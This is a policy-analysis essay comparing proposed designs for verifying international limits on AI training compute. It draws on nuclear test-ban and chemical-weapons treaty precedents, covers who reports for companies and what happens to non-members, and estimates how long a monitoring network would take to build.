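Daley's main claim is that the usual problems of verification make one another worse in AI:

1. A government fears that its rival will learn secrets from the data it hands over. It has to consider what the rival's future software might extract from records stored today.
2. It therefore hands over less.
3. With less data, the rival is less sure that the government is complying. Better analysis recovers some certainty, but it also makes it harder to say what else the data reveal.
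4. In the rival's capital, opponents of the agreement and agencies whose consent it needs cite the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
5. Meeting that standard takes more access, and the first government now has more to fear than at the start.

A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement less likely, because it frightens the side being monitored as well as reassuring the other. This is a useful correction to the many papers that treat verification as an engineering problem. The argument rests on history and logic, because no government has yet negotiated over compute data. The loop can also be broken. Inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first years of START I, so governments that want a treaty can accept some doubt at the fourth step. Daley's own case assumes that both sides want a treaty, at least enough to value a warning.

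His remedy is a requirement he calls "filterability". The system must separate the answer to the compliance question from everything around it, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they see. The inspected side must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley would have the technical staff state in advance what each channel could reveal beyond that answer, test how much leaks when somebody asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other sources, and limit how long anyone keeps the data.

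MIRI's *Article X* falls short of this. It requires inspectors to protect the inspected country's secrets and pass on only what is pertinent, and it gives that country a say in who joins the team. Daley says of such arrangements that "trust the inspector" is no security architecture. The sealed data centres and simple network devices in the Oxford report come closer to what he wants, but nobody has shown that they work. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it "conjecture" that a whole regime could do the same against a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would do nothing about satellites and spies, and Daley expects filterability only to slow the loop.

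### Chip totals as a test case

Coarse data should be easy to share. Suppose each country reported one number a year, its total stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. For most countries, this would reveal little that chip sellers don't already know, but it would be enough to rule out very large training runs on their own chips. These countries could share their totals with everyone, as the CTBT's members share seismic data, and this would largely prevent Daley's loop.

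For the two leading powers, total compute is itself a secret. If a country reports a million H100-equivalents, its rival learns that the country could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at half speed. A monitor needs that figure, but the same figure shows how fast the country could mobilise in a crisis, so no filter can provide the first without revealing the second. An honest Chinese total would also help American officials work out how many chips smugglers had brought in, which Scher and colleagues can estimate only very roughly.

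If a site with 23,000 chips reported its use every week, a 100-day training run would show up as a plateau about 14 weeks long. A competitor could see when training began and ended, and guess when to expect the new model. Daley warns that a series of totals can reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. A yearly average would hide the dates, but it would also hide a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same chips about a day, or 0.3% of the year.

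Filtering is therefore easiest for the data that are least useful for judging compliance. A monitoring body needs detailed records to check compliance with a low threshold, and the only filter available now is an institution that reads them and publishes a yes or no. MIRI's agency would work roughly like this, but the other members would have to trust its verdict. The CTBT could let its members judge compliance themselves only because it also gave them the evidence.

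### What full sharing gives small states

The best argument for the CTBT's rule is that a country without spy satellites or a worldwide monitoring network of its own receives the same readings as the United States, and can disagree with Washington on the basis of evidence. Norway, with fewer than six million people, does this regularly through NORSAR, its national data centre. Under the coalition agreement, a country of Norway's size would have to obey limits that the United States and China enforce, with no right to see the data behind an accusation.

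However, equal access helps only those who can interpret the data. Universities in many countries employ people who can read a seismic record, but few governments could tell from a data centre's logs whether somebody had trained a model. An AI body would help small states more by sharing registers, test results and its reasons for clearing a run than by sending them raw logs. The Carnegie Council has a similar aim for one of the observatory's registries, which would record how governments had tested and used particular AI systems, to help countries that can't afford to do the testing.

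### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

Governments and monitoring bodies can disagree about what the same data show. In February 2026 the United States publicly accused China of having carried out a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. China denied this. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. An American official then cited a signal from a seismic station in Kazakhstan and said it was very unlikely to have come from anything but an explosion. The CTBTO replied that the signal came from two small events, far below the level at which its network can identify a nuclear test, and that it couldn't determine their cause from its data alone.

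The signal fits both readings. NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tons presumably assumes an ordinary, unmuffled explosion. Setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity can weaken its signal by a factor of up to about 70, so the same record could come from a muffled test of roughly 200 to 1,000 tons. It could also come from something harmless. An analyst needs other evidence to choose between them, such as satellite images or intercepted messages. If the United States has any, it has not shared it with the CTBTO's members. They can confirm that something shook the ground, but they have to decide how far to trust the United States about what caused it.

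Even so, the other governments are better off than they would be under most of the AI designs. They could examine the signal themselves, and a Norwegian institute gave an estimate of its size that anyone could compare with the American claim. By contrast, if the United States accused China of a hidden training run under the coalition agreement, only those two governments would hold the records, and China could block both the inspection and the verdict.

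The CTBT provides for on-site inspections to investigate ambiguous signals. In 2020, inspectors could have looked for radioactive gases, which can seep to the surface for weeks or months after an underground explosion. The short-lived gases from any test that year have now decayed. Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, notes that no state can order an inspection until the treaty enters into force. Until then, he wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to hold technical talks about very small explosions at their former test sites and agree on ways to reassure one another.

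## Do states or firms take part, and who reports?

Only states can join the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT), which works well enough because only states have ever carried out nuclear tests. Article III requires each member to forbid tests by people and companies on its territory and to name a national authority to deal with the treaty's organization in Vienna. Large AI models, however, mostly come from companies, which cannot sign treaties. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest. These firms have the code, logs and staff that a monitoring body would want access to.

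Some designs make each government responsible for the companies on its territory. Others have an international office judge how well governments regulate their companies, and a few would collect information directly from companies.

### Governments that answer for their companies

In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, each member state promises not to train models above the ceiling and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The government also files the reports. If a private laboratory plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, its government must notify the technical body before the run starts. A government that discovers an undeclared run must report and stop it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves. The laboratory's own duties come from national law.

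Scher and colleagues point out that the United States has changed its domestic law to carry out treaties before. Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1998, after the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act that bound American companies. They suggest the US government could move privately owned chips into monitored buildings by using eminent domain, its power to take property for public use if it pays compensation.

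MIRI's draft treaty likewise has governments report for their companies. In Daley's US-China arrangement, too, only states would be parties, though laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators would keep the records. Baker and colleagues explain that states are the natural parties because a government may fall behind if it restrains its own companies and a rival does not. It therefore wants evidence about everything the rival country is doing, whether through companies or ministries.

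Governments, unlike international secretariats, can search offices, fine companies and imprison their managers. But the government that has to report a company's violation may also be its customer or military partner. The test ban's sensors avoid this conflict of interest, but nothing comparable exists for medium-sized training runs, so an AI body would depend much more on the reporting government's honesty. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive facilities to have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. That is reasonable for an army's data centre, but it also gives companies with military contracts a way to avoid some foreign inspections.

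It isn't always clear which government should report. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and rents 23,000 H100s there to a French developer. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Emirati government would list the chips because they are on its territory, and the French government would seem to have to report the run because the developer is in its jurisdiction. Belfield describes an American rule that made US companies tell their government about large computing jobs in their foreign data centres, so the US government might report the run too. Each government might also assume that another was reporting. The chemical weapons treaty largely avoids this problem by making the country where a plant stands declare it. This would work for a list of chips, but the training code belongs to a company in France, and an Emirati official may have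 no power to demand it.

### What the chemical weapons treaty asks of companies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want their AI organisation to follow the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), "especially for industry participation", but they do not describe how that participation works. The details matter because chemical companies are the best precedent outside the nuclear industry for private firms under regular international inspection.

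The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no civilian use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses in large quantities to make plastics. A factory that works with thiodiglycol goes through these steps:

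1. If it makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year, it reports this to its country's national authority.
2. The national authority combines the reports from its companies into a declaration to the OPCW. One declaration each year covers past activity and another covers plans for the next year.
3. Above ten tonnes a year, the factory is open to routine inspection. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours.
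4. Officials of the host country accompany the inspectors, and the company can protect trade secrets that have nothing to do with the declaration.

The thresholds for phosgene are higher, at 30 tonnes for a declaration and 200 for an inspection, which normally lasts a day. The company does not join any international body. It reports to its own government, but foreign inspectors can enter the building and compare the report with what is there.

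An AI version could copy this fairly closely. Developers might declare runs above 10²⁵ FLOP to a national authority and face inspections above 10²⁶, the same tenfold gap as between the treaty's two thresholds for Schedule 2. Inspectors would have a harder task, because they can test a sample from a chemical plant within hours but can learn little from a rack of chips about the work it did last month. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. A hundred inspectors could probably cover the few companies that train the largest models, but they could not cover every group of more than 16 chips.

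National law can also limit a treaty's effect. The 1998 US act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Many other members took years to pass the laws that make their companies report, and some still have gaps. Such delays and gaps would matter less for AI at first, because only a few countries have companies that train large models.

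The Uppsala design has operators volunteer their telemetry, unlike the OPCW model, which requires chemical companies to report. Voluntary reporting would make the system easier to start.

### Inspecting the company or its regulator

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect verification. In direct verification, a state or an international body examines the activity, for example by inspecting a data centre. In indirect verification, it instead judges how well another institution, usually a national regulator, does that job. Verifiers tend to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, while the party being verified tends to prefer the indirect kind because its own regulator can keep its most valuable secrets within the country. Harack and colleagues leave the choice between them open.

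Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries is the clearest indirect design, because only national regulators would deal with the companies. Harack and colleagues also describe a version in which states send experts to examine other states, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do.

Aviation shows both the appeal and the risk of relying on national regulators. For decades, other countries largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify American aircraft, which saved them from repeating its work. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. An international body that only certified national AI regulators would have the same difficulty if one were too close to a leading company, and might discover the problem only after an accident.

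Belfield's agency is closer to direct verification, though it would begin with the national institutes. The chemical weapons treaty combines certification with direct verification, with reports that pass through the national authority and inspectors who enter the plant. This seems the most promising approach for companies. Certification alone could be enough for allies that already trust one another's regulators, but not for the United States and China, which would surely insist on seeing each other's data centres.

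According to Harack and colleagues, an international institution is most useful when an agreement has complicated procedures and at least three members. Two governments may not need one. The institution must also be open enough for its members to trust it, but not so open that secrets leak. People often argue over whether the IAEA gets this balance right.

### Companies that report for themselves

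OHGOOD, the non-profit chip register, would deal with companies directly, and no government would have to join before it started. The refundable deposit on each new chip would need agreement only from chip manufacturers, and there are few of them to persuade. That is an advantage over a treaty. However, a manufacturer that paid deposits voluntarily would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits while its competitors did neither, so some government would probably have to make the deposit compulsory.

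*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its own government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check that the developer had done so before letting it use a large number of chips. The Board compares this to airlines having to check passenger lists and banks having to check customers' identities. The scheme would initially cover only large runs and could later become a licensing system. The Board stresses that developers' own reports cannot replace outside oversight.

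This is a sensible way to bring firms in, and many of the people who worked on other designs would agree. Mauricio Baker, Ben Harack, Aaron Scher and Robert Trager all took part in the expert discussion behind the brief, so its support for monitoring compute is not independent of theirs. The Board notes as a weakness that developers could rent chips in a country outside the scheme. Another weakness is that Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, where they would be checking their own notices. Someone else would have to confirm those notices, perhaps the chip supplier or a government inspector.

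Companies have already made promises to governments without a treaty. According to Belfield, sixteen AI companies committed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish policies on how they would handle increasingly capable models. He suggests that a permanent summit secretariat could check whether they keep these promises. Companies' record so far is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite cases in which leading companies did not meet their commitments to invest in safety, rushed products out or suppressed whistleblowers. They still see a use for voluntary commitments, as pilot projects in which companies and safety institutes test monitoring methods before any government requires them.

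One of Belfield's proposals would largely remove the distinction between states and firms. The United States and its allies would set up a public-private partnership to carry out the largest training runs at a few secure sites. The partnership would start with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining projects. A monitoring body would then have few sites to watch inside the alliance. But governments would own part of what they were supposed to regulate, and China would have more reason to treat the largest runs as a military project.

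### What members gain and what cheats lose

Belfield would withhold chips from companies as well as countries, so a company that refused oversight could not amass enough advanced chips to train the largest models. He expects the supplying countries to cooperate because a country that regulates its own AI companies would not want to supply a "compute haven" whose lax rules would attract developers. He also points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the dual-use nuclear goods that exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

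Belfield accepts that withholding chips has drawbacks. It rewards smuggling and encourages countries to build their own chip industries. Critics could call it unfair, as they do the NPT, because some states would decide who may have a powerful technology. It could also increase tension with China. Belfield answers that American export controls already cut China off, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. So the United States is not currently using access to chips as an incentive for China, the country whose participation matters most.

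Chip companies could also gain from monitoring. Baker and colleagues note that export controls cover whole countries and so block harmless uses along with military ones. If sellers could verify what buyers did with the chips, governments might replace country-wide bans with checks on buyers, and sellers would earn more. Harack and colleagues are more cautious and think states could already verify an agreement to share chips, but only if the seller considers the remaining risk of misuse tolerable.

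Shared benefits are another reason for states to join. Belfield's agency would help members with skills, computing equipment and joint projects for the public good, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. A French government commission had already recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation to set binding standards. The IAEA has 178 members out of 193 UN states, probably in part because of its assistance. But such help appeals mostly to countries without large AI companies, which have the least to report.

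Trager and colleagues propose that countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from places not certified by the international organisation they propose. Unlike a chip embargo, this could hurt a country that makes its own chips, provided it wants to export. Deciding which goods involve AI would be difficult, because almost every large manufacturer will soon use it somewhere.

Trade rules can give companies a reason to support a treaty. The chemical weapons treaty forbids members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. During the US Senate's 1997 ratification debate, the American chemical industry's association supported the treaty and warned that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. AI companies would have a similar reason to lobby for their country to join a treaty that cut nonmembers off from AI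 chips.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to discourage members from leaving an agreement. Each member could place some of its AI chips in a jointly guarded data centre in a neutral country, and would lose them if it left. This would make its participation more credible. Members could increase the share together as they came to trust each other. Licences that chips need in order to run could have a similar effect. If another party issued them, a country that withdrew might find that its hardware stopped working. The issuer would also have power over honest members, which few governments would accept unless each side could switch off the other's chips. The parties could instead divide the power to issue licences among several of them, but if all had to agree, any one could block every licence.

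### Countries that stay outside

The nuclear test ban cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states and took effect in 1997. It now has 193 members, though Israel has not ratified it and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. An AI treaty would do better to avoid a long list of indispensable countries, but it can't simply rely on the first 65 to join, because most large training runs take place in very few countries.

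Scher and colleagues are the most explicit about outsiders. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, and inspectors could monitor that work, though members could forbid this too. Members could make and own chips under supervision without fear that others would act against them, which Scher and colleagues count as a reason to join. They also worry that a country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then leave, so sales of such machines would need the consent of the whole council, even between members.

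These measures are severe because Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The world has survived exceptions to the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea acquired them after joining. Scher and colleagues don't think it could safely allow similar exceptions for superintelligence, but someone with less extreme fears could accept a few countries staying outside the agreement.

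Belfield's plan would let members take a middle course by selling outsiders chips whose connections to other chips are too slow for large training runs, while keeping full-speed chips for themselves. Chips might also need a regular certificate from the supplying side, so that smuggled chips would slow down or stop working. Both measures depend on hardware that nobody has yet proved secure against a determined state.

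Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips but cannot join most treaties as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the United States and the agency. Beijing tolerates this arrangement for nuclear material, but it might be harder to persuade if Chinese officials sat on the council that supervised Taiwan's most important industry.

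| Design | States it needs at the start | Who reports | What a country that stays out faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, then as many as possible | Governments, for every company in their jurisdiction | No chips or machines to make them; sanctions, and sabotage of projects as a last resort |
| US-China reference case (Daley) | Two | Companies keep records; a joint secretariat gets extracts | Nothing |
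| International AI Agency (Belfield) | The few that make advanced chips and their equipment | National institutes, later data centres | No large purchases of advanced chips |
| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues) | Enough large importers to make exclusion costly | National regulators | Limits on its exports |
| Global AI Monitoring Network (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Not specified | Operators that volunteer, and holders of power and trade data | Not specified |
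| OHGOOD | None | Chip makers, buyers and cloud companies | Closer checks on chips sold there |
| Reporting through cloud companies (UN Scientific Advisory Board) | Those that host large cloud providers | Developers, with a check by the provider | Its developers may lose access to large providers |

The United States and China could exchange warnings without any other country's participation or permission, but a limit on training that covered only those two would be enough for only a short time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates based on how models compared in 2025, but whatever the exact gap, the two governments could begin a halt themselves and would need others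 to join before long to maintain it.

The United States and China could not fully track chips on their own, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control important parts of the supply chain. Belfield's chip agreement could operate among these four and the United States. That group could find out where most new chips went but would have no inspectors in China. A US-China council would have inspectors there but would need the other four to keep its inventory complete. Including all six from the start, with Taiwan under a separate arrangement, would address both gaps, but it would bring the dispute over export controls into the council's first meeting.

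### What governments and companies had offered by December 2026

The largest step by governments was a dialogue between the United States and China. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). President Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the name is meant more broadly than it sounds. The agreement also included a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

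Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November that, through the dialogue, the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that they would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to Bessent in Rediff, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xi said that AI should remain under human control.

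This comes closer than any other published design to the warnings in Daley's reference case, but it lacks the declarations and joint secretariat that would make the warnings checkable, and it depends on each government deciding to tell the other. Harack and colleagues think states could today verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits, but not a joint system for detecting emergencies in computing. They rate the chances of verifying such a system as only "maybe", even after five years of serious effort. An exchange of testing methods could therefore work soon, but a promise to report every serious incident would be hard to check, since a government that kept quiet about an incident in a private laboratory might never be found out.

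Companies' proposals concerned national law. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a US federal law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The developers of the most advanced models would have to test them, publish a summary of the results, explain how they assess catastrophic risks and describe each model's abilities. Anthropic says California and New York already require this. The proposed law would also require regular reports on a developer's overall risks and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

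Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay the same month. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants outside testers to examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, which is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

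Several designs depend on a national agency of this kind. Trager and colleagues' organisation would need a regulator in each country that it could certify, and an AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would need a national authority to collect companies' reports. However, Amodei compares the agency's role to inspecting an aircraft before it enters service, and by the time an inspector tests a finished model, the training run is over. To supply information to a body that monitors training runs, the agency would also need advance notice of each run, including the amount of compute and the location. It would then need legal permission to share this information with foreigners, which is the requirement companies are most likely to resist.

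The reports that Anthropic wants developers to publish could be useful abroad without any such permission. Staff at the Carnegie Council's Global AI Observatory could add them to its registries as soon as they appeared. The reports would contain what each company chose to say about its models, and probably little about chips or undeclared runs.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board would let a developer notify either an international body or its own government before training, whereas Scher and colleagues would have the developer's government notify the international body. If most developers notified their own governments, the international body would know only what governments passed on, as in Scher and colleagues' design. The Board's scientists speak for themselves and not for the UN, and they leave the political obstacles out of their brief.

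## How long would a monitoring network take to build?

Even if governments agreed on who reports to whom, the monitoring system would still have to be built, and the nuclear test-ban network shows how long that can take. Scientists spent 20 years preparing it before the 1996 treaty, and the CTBTO in Vienna has been building it since. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most of the AI designs are meant to produce something useful much sooner. Whether that is realistic depends on what caused the delays in the nuclear case, since some have no counterpart in AI and others would probably be worse.

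### Twenty years of practice

The first official estimates of what seismometers could detect were unreliable. In September 1957 the United States carried out the Rainier test, the first underground explosion that kept all its radioactive products in the rock. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, announced that seismometers had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away. Seismologists protested, and the official figure rose to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. That recording was also weak evidence, since it showed many signals of about the same size that day. This account comes from *The GSE Story* by Console (2025), a seismologist who later took part in the work for Italy.

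In July 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to monitor a test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten sensors. This network would have correctly identified 90% of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the other 10%, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100. Nobody built the network, but the 1996 test-ban treaty provides for 170 seismic stations.

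Experts kept meeting for years without producing a system. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce one, and that governments should set up a standing group with a clear mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up such a group, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976. Experts and officials from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, attended its first four sessions.

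The group's first design had two levels. Stations would routinely send short reports with the time, frequency and strength of each signal, and would send the full recording only when somebody asked for it. Telex lines in the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second, so little else was practical. The group then tested its ideas in three large exercises, mainly with natural earthquakes:

1. In 1984 stations exchanged the short reports, mostly over the network that weather services use.
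2. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings as well, over faster links that carried about 3 megabytes a day. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and near Washington analysed the results. Today the daily volume is about 36 gigabytes.
3. From January 1995 to February 2000 a single prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, ran continuously. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre drew on over 200 facilities and listed 99,212 events.

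The UN adopted the treaty while the third exercise was running, so the treaty's monitoring provisions described a system that already worked as a prototype. The treaty's organization in Vienna took over the prototype's software in stages, finishing in early 2002. By then the treaty had added three more kinds of sensor, whose networks follow the same pattern as the seismic network.

The group practised on earthquakes, so no government had to reveal anything about its bombs. AI researchers could similarly practise on harmless training runs, but they would have a harder time finding partners. Seismologists in every country already studied the same earthquakes and gained from sharing recordings, whereas companies that train large models compete with one another and keep their methods secret.

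### Twenty-eight years of construction

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1976 | The Geneva conference sets up the Group of Scientific Experts |
| 1984, 1991, 1995 | The group begins its three technical tests |
| September 1996 | The UN General Assembly adopts the treaty |
| November 1996 | The signatories found the Preparatory Commission |
| March 1997 | Its staff start work in Vienna |
| 2021 | The monitoring system is 92% complete |
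| Mid-2023 | 291 certified stations |
| June 2025 | 292 certified, 301 installed |
| December 2025 | 293 certified, 301 installed |

If the treaty had taken effect in September 1998, the earliest possible date, the staff would have had 18 months to finish the network, which is still incomplete. They have certified about ten stations a year on average, but only two since mid-2023. At that recent rate, the remaining 28 would take another 35 years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because eight of the 28 are already installed and need only testing and approval. Two more are under construction, five are in contract talks, and work on 13 has not begun.

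The CTBTO's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.15 billion by its own figures, and roughly 80% of that went on verification. Installing and upgrading stations cost $558 million, or just under $2 million per installed station. The 2025 budget was $139 million.

*The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (Giovannini, 2021) cites sources in the organisation who put the cost of building and running the stations at nearly $1 billion, against an initial estimate of about $80 million. Running costs explain part of that gap, but the $558 million for installation and upgrades alone is about seven times the initial estimate. This gives reason to expect that an AI monitoring network would also exceed its planned budget or schedule.

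### Science, sites, hosts, money and politics

Scientific difficulty accounts for little of the delay since 1997. The seismic stations have 20 years of testing behind them, but they are no closer to completion than the other main types. The organisation has certified 90% of the primary seismic stations, 90% of the infrasound stations and 91% of the radionuclide stations. Only the hydroacoustic network, which has just 11 stations, is complete. Scientific difficulty matters more for the detectors of radioactive gases, which have to distinguish traces of a bomb from a background of natural and industrial sources. The treaty foresees 40 of these detectors, of which 26 are certified, and engineers are still developing a more sensitive generation.

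With AI, unfinished research would be one of the main causes of delay, at least for a body that wants to know what chips are computing. Most of the devices for this exist only as designs, and nobody has tested them together against an opponent who cheats. AI verification is closer to where seismic monitoring was in 1976 than in 1996. It could move faster, because a test needs a cluster of chips and a few weeks, while the seismologists had to wait for better telecommunications.

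Finding and preparing sites took a great deal of work for the nuclear test-ban network and would take very little for AI. The treaty lists each station, and many are in places that are hard to reach, such as Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic and Palmer Station in Antarctica. Surveyors have to check each site for background noise before anyone builds. A large data centre already has power, fast cables, guards and a known address. But the list of data centres changes every month as companies open new ones, so a treaty with a fixed annex of sites would be out of date before it was ratified.

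Agreements with host states are a more worrying precedent. The Vienna organisation wants one with each of the 89 host countries, to exempt its equipment from taxes and customs duties and give it legal protection. After 28 years, 50 countries have signed and 42 of the agreements are in force. Many stations work without one, but repairs are slower and more expensive when customs officers hold up spare parts, and the organisation had to send 381 shipments in 2025. These agreements cover instruments that reveal almost nothing about the host. An AI body would ask for access to the most valuable computers in the country, and would need cooperation from their owners as well as the government.

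A compute-monitoring network would also need fewer host countries than a seismic one, since a handful of countries have most of the large data centres, but each refusal would leave a bigger gap in coverage. Seismic waves cross borders, so if one country hosts no station, its neighbours' stations can still record what happens there, whereas a meter in one data centre can't measure what happens in another.

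Money would be a smaller obstacle. The 23,000 H100s for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $690 million at $30,000 each, more than the Vienna organisation has spent on installing and upgrading its stations in 28 years, so AI companies could easily pay for monitoring equipment if a law required it. Maintenance might be easier too, because data centres replace their chips every few years and could install new monitoring devices at the same time. Seismic stations stay in service for decades, and much of their equipment is past its planned life. In 2025 staff had to repair or otherwise support more than 130 stations while certifying one new one, and the signatories have agreed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that will not rise even to match inflation.

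Politics did the most to slow the nuclear network and would probably do the same in AI. According to Giovannini, governments paid generously in the first years because they expected the treaty to take effect soon. Then India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the war in Kosovo strained relations between Washington and Moscow. Construction slowed but never stopped, partly because many governments, including the American one, found that the data added to what their own intelligence could supply. Supporters also hoped that a working system would persuade the remaining countries to ratify, which it has not done so far. Politics can also speed construction. CTBTO credits political agreements and persuasion for recent progress in countries where little or nothing had happened before.

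According to Giovannini, nobody can change the nuclear network's technical design until the treaty takes effect, which is also a problem. Satellites seemed too expensive to include in 1996, and they are still not part of the system even though they have since become cheap. The nuclear network can work with a fixed design, but an AI network whose methods stayed the same for even three years would be useless. Its founding agreement would have to let technical staff change the methods from the first day, whether or not every country had ratified.

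### How long the AI designers expect to need

The AI designs give few dates. Harack and colleagues are the most specific, estimating that verifying rules on data centre computing would take five years of serious effort, though they also speak of "a few years". They mean verification at scale, so that time has to cover designing, making and installing their network devices and building the neutral data centre. But states that pool money or chips for a joint project can already verify that nobody misuses these resources, much as members of earlier joint institutions such as the European Coal and Steel Community could.

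Five years seems possible for the engineering, but the work could take longer because the steps depend on each other. Rivals will not install a device until their own experts have examined it, and if they find a flaw, the device has to be redesigned. The Group of Scientific Experts took eight years to reach its first large test, even though it needed only instruments that already existed.

Scher and colleagues describe six stages without dates and call them a hypothetical path:

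1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, begin to track chips and start research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and data centres, and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test together how to verify what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect, with its ceiling on training and its monitored sites.
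5. Researchers use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it safely.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 roughly matches part of the second stage. The paper's only firm schedule, for registering chip clusters, starts with the fourth stage. By then, officials should already know where all clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents are, and should have trained staff and prepared secure buildings for the chips that have to move. The test ban had a Preparatory Commission for this kind of work, but Scher and colleagues leave it to governments to do before any agreement binds them.

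Belfield expects his institutions to take "years or decades" and puts a date on only one phase, the first tests of new models by national institutes in 2025. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency did not agree its model for full inspections until 13 years after its founding. His phases allow for similarly slow growth. Each has some use without the next, so an agency that stalled halfway would still be worth having. This makes his plan safer than one that works only once every device is in place.

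Daley thinks decades would be too long for AI, so he wants the joint tests run in short cycles. They would measure what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks, and how quickly it gives warning. He calls the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model, because its members worked within an arms-control system that already existed. AI has no equivalent of the Geneva conference, which gave the seismologists a mandate, a meeting place and a route to the negotiators.

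### A moving target

The nuclear test monitoring network could take decades to build without becoming obsolete, because a kiloton of explosive shakes the ground as hard today as it did in 1958. But the compute and training runs that an AI network would monitor change every year.

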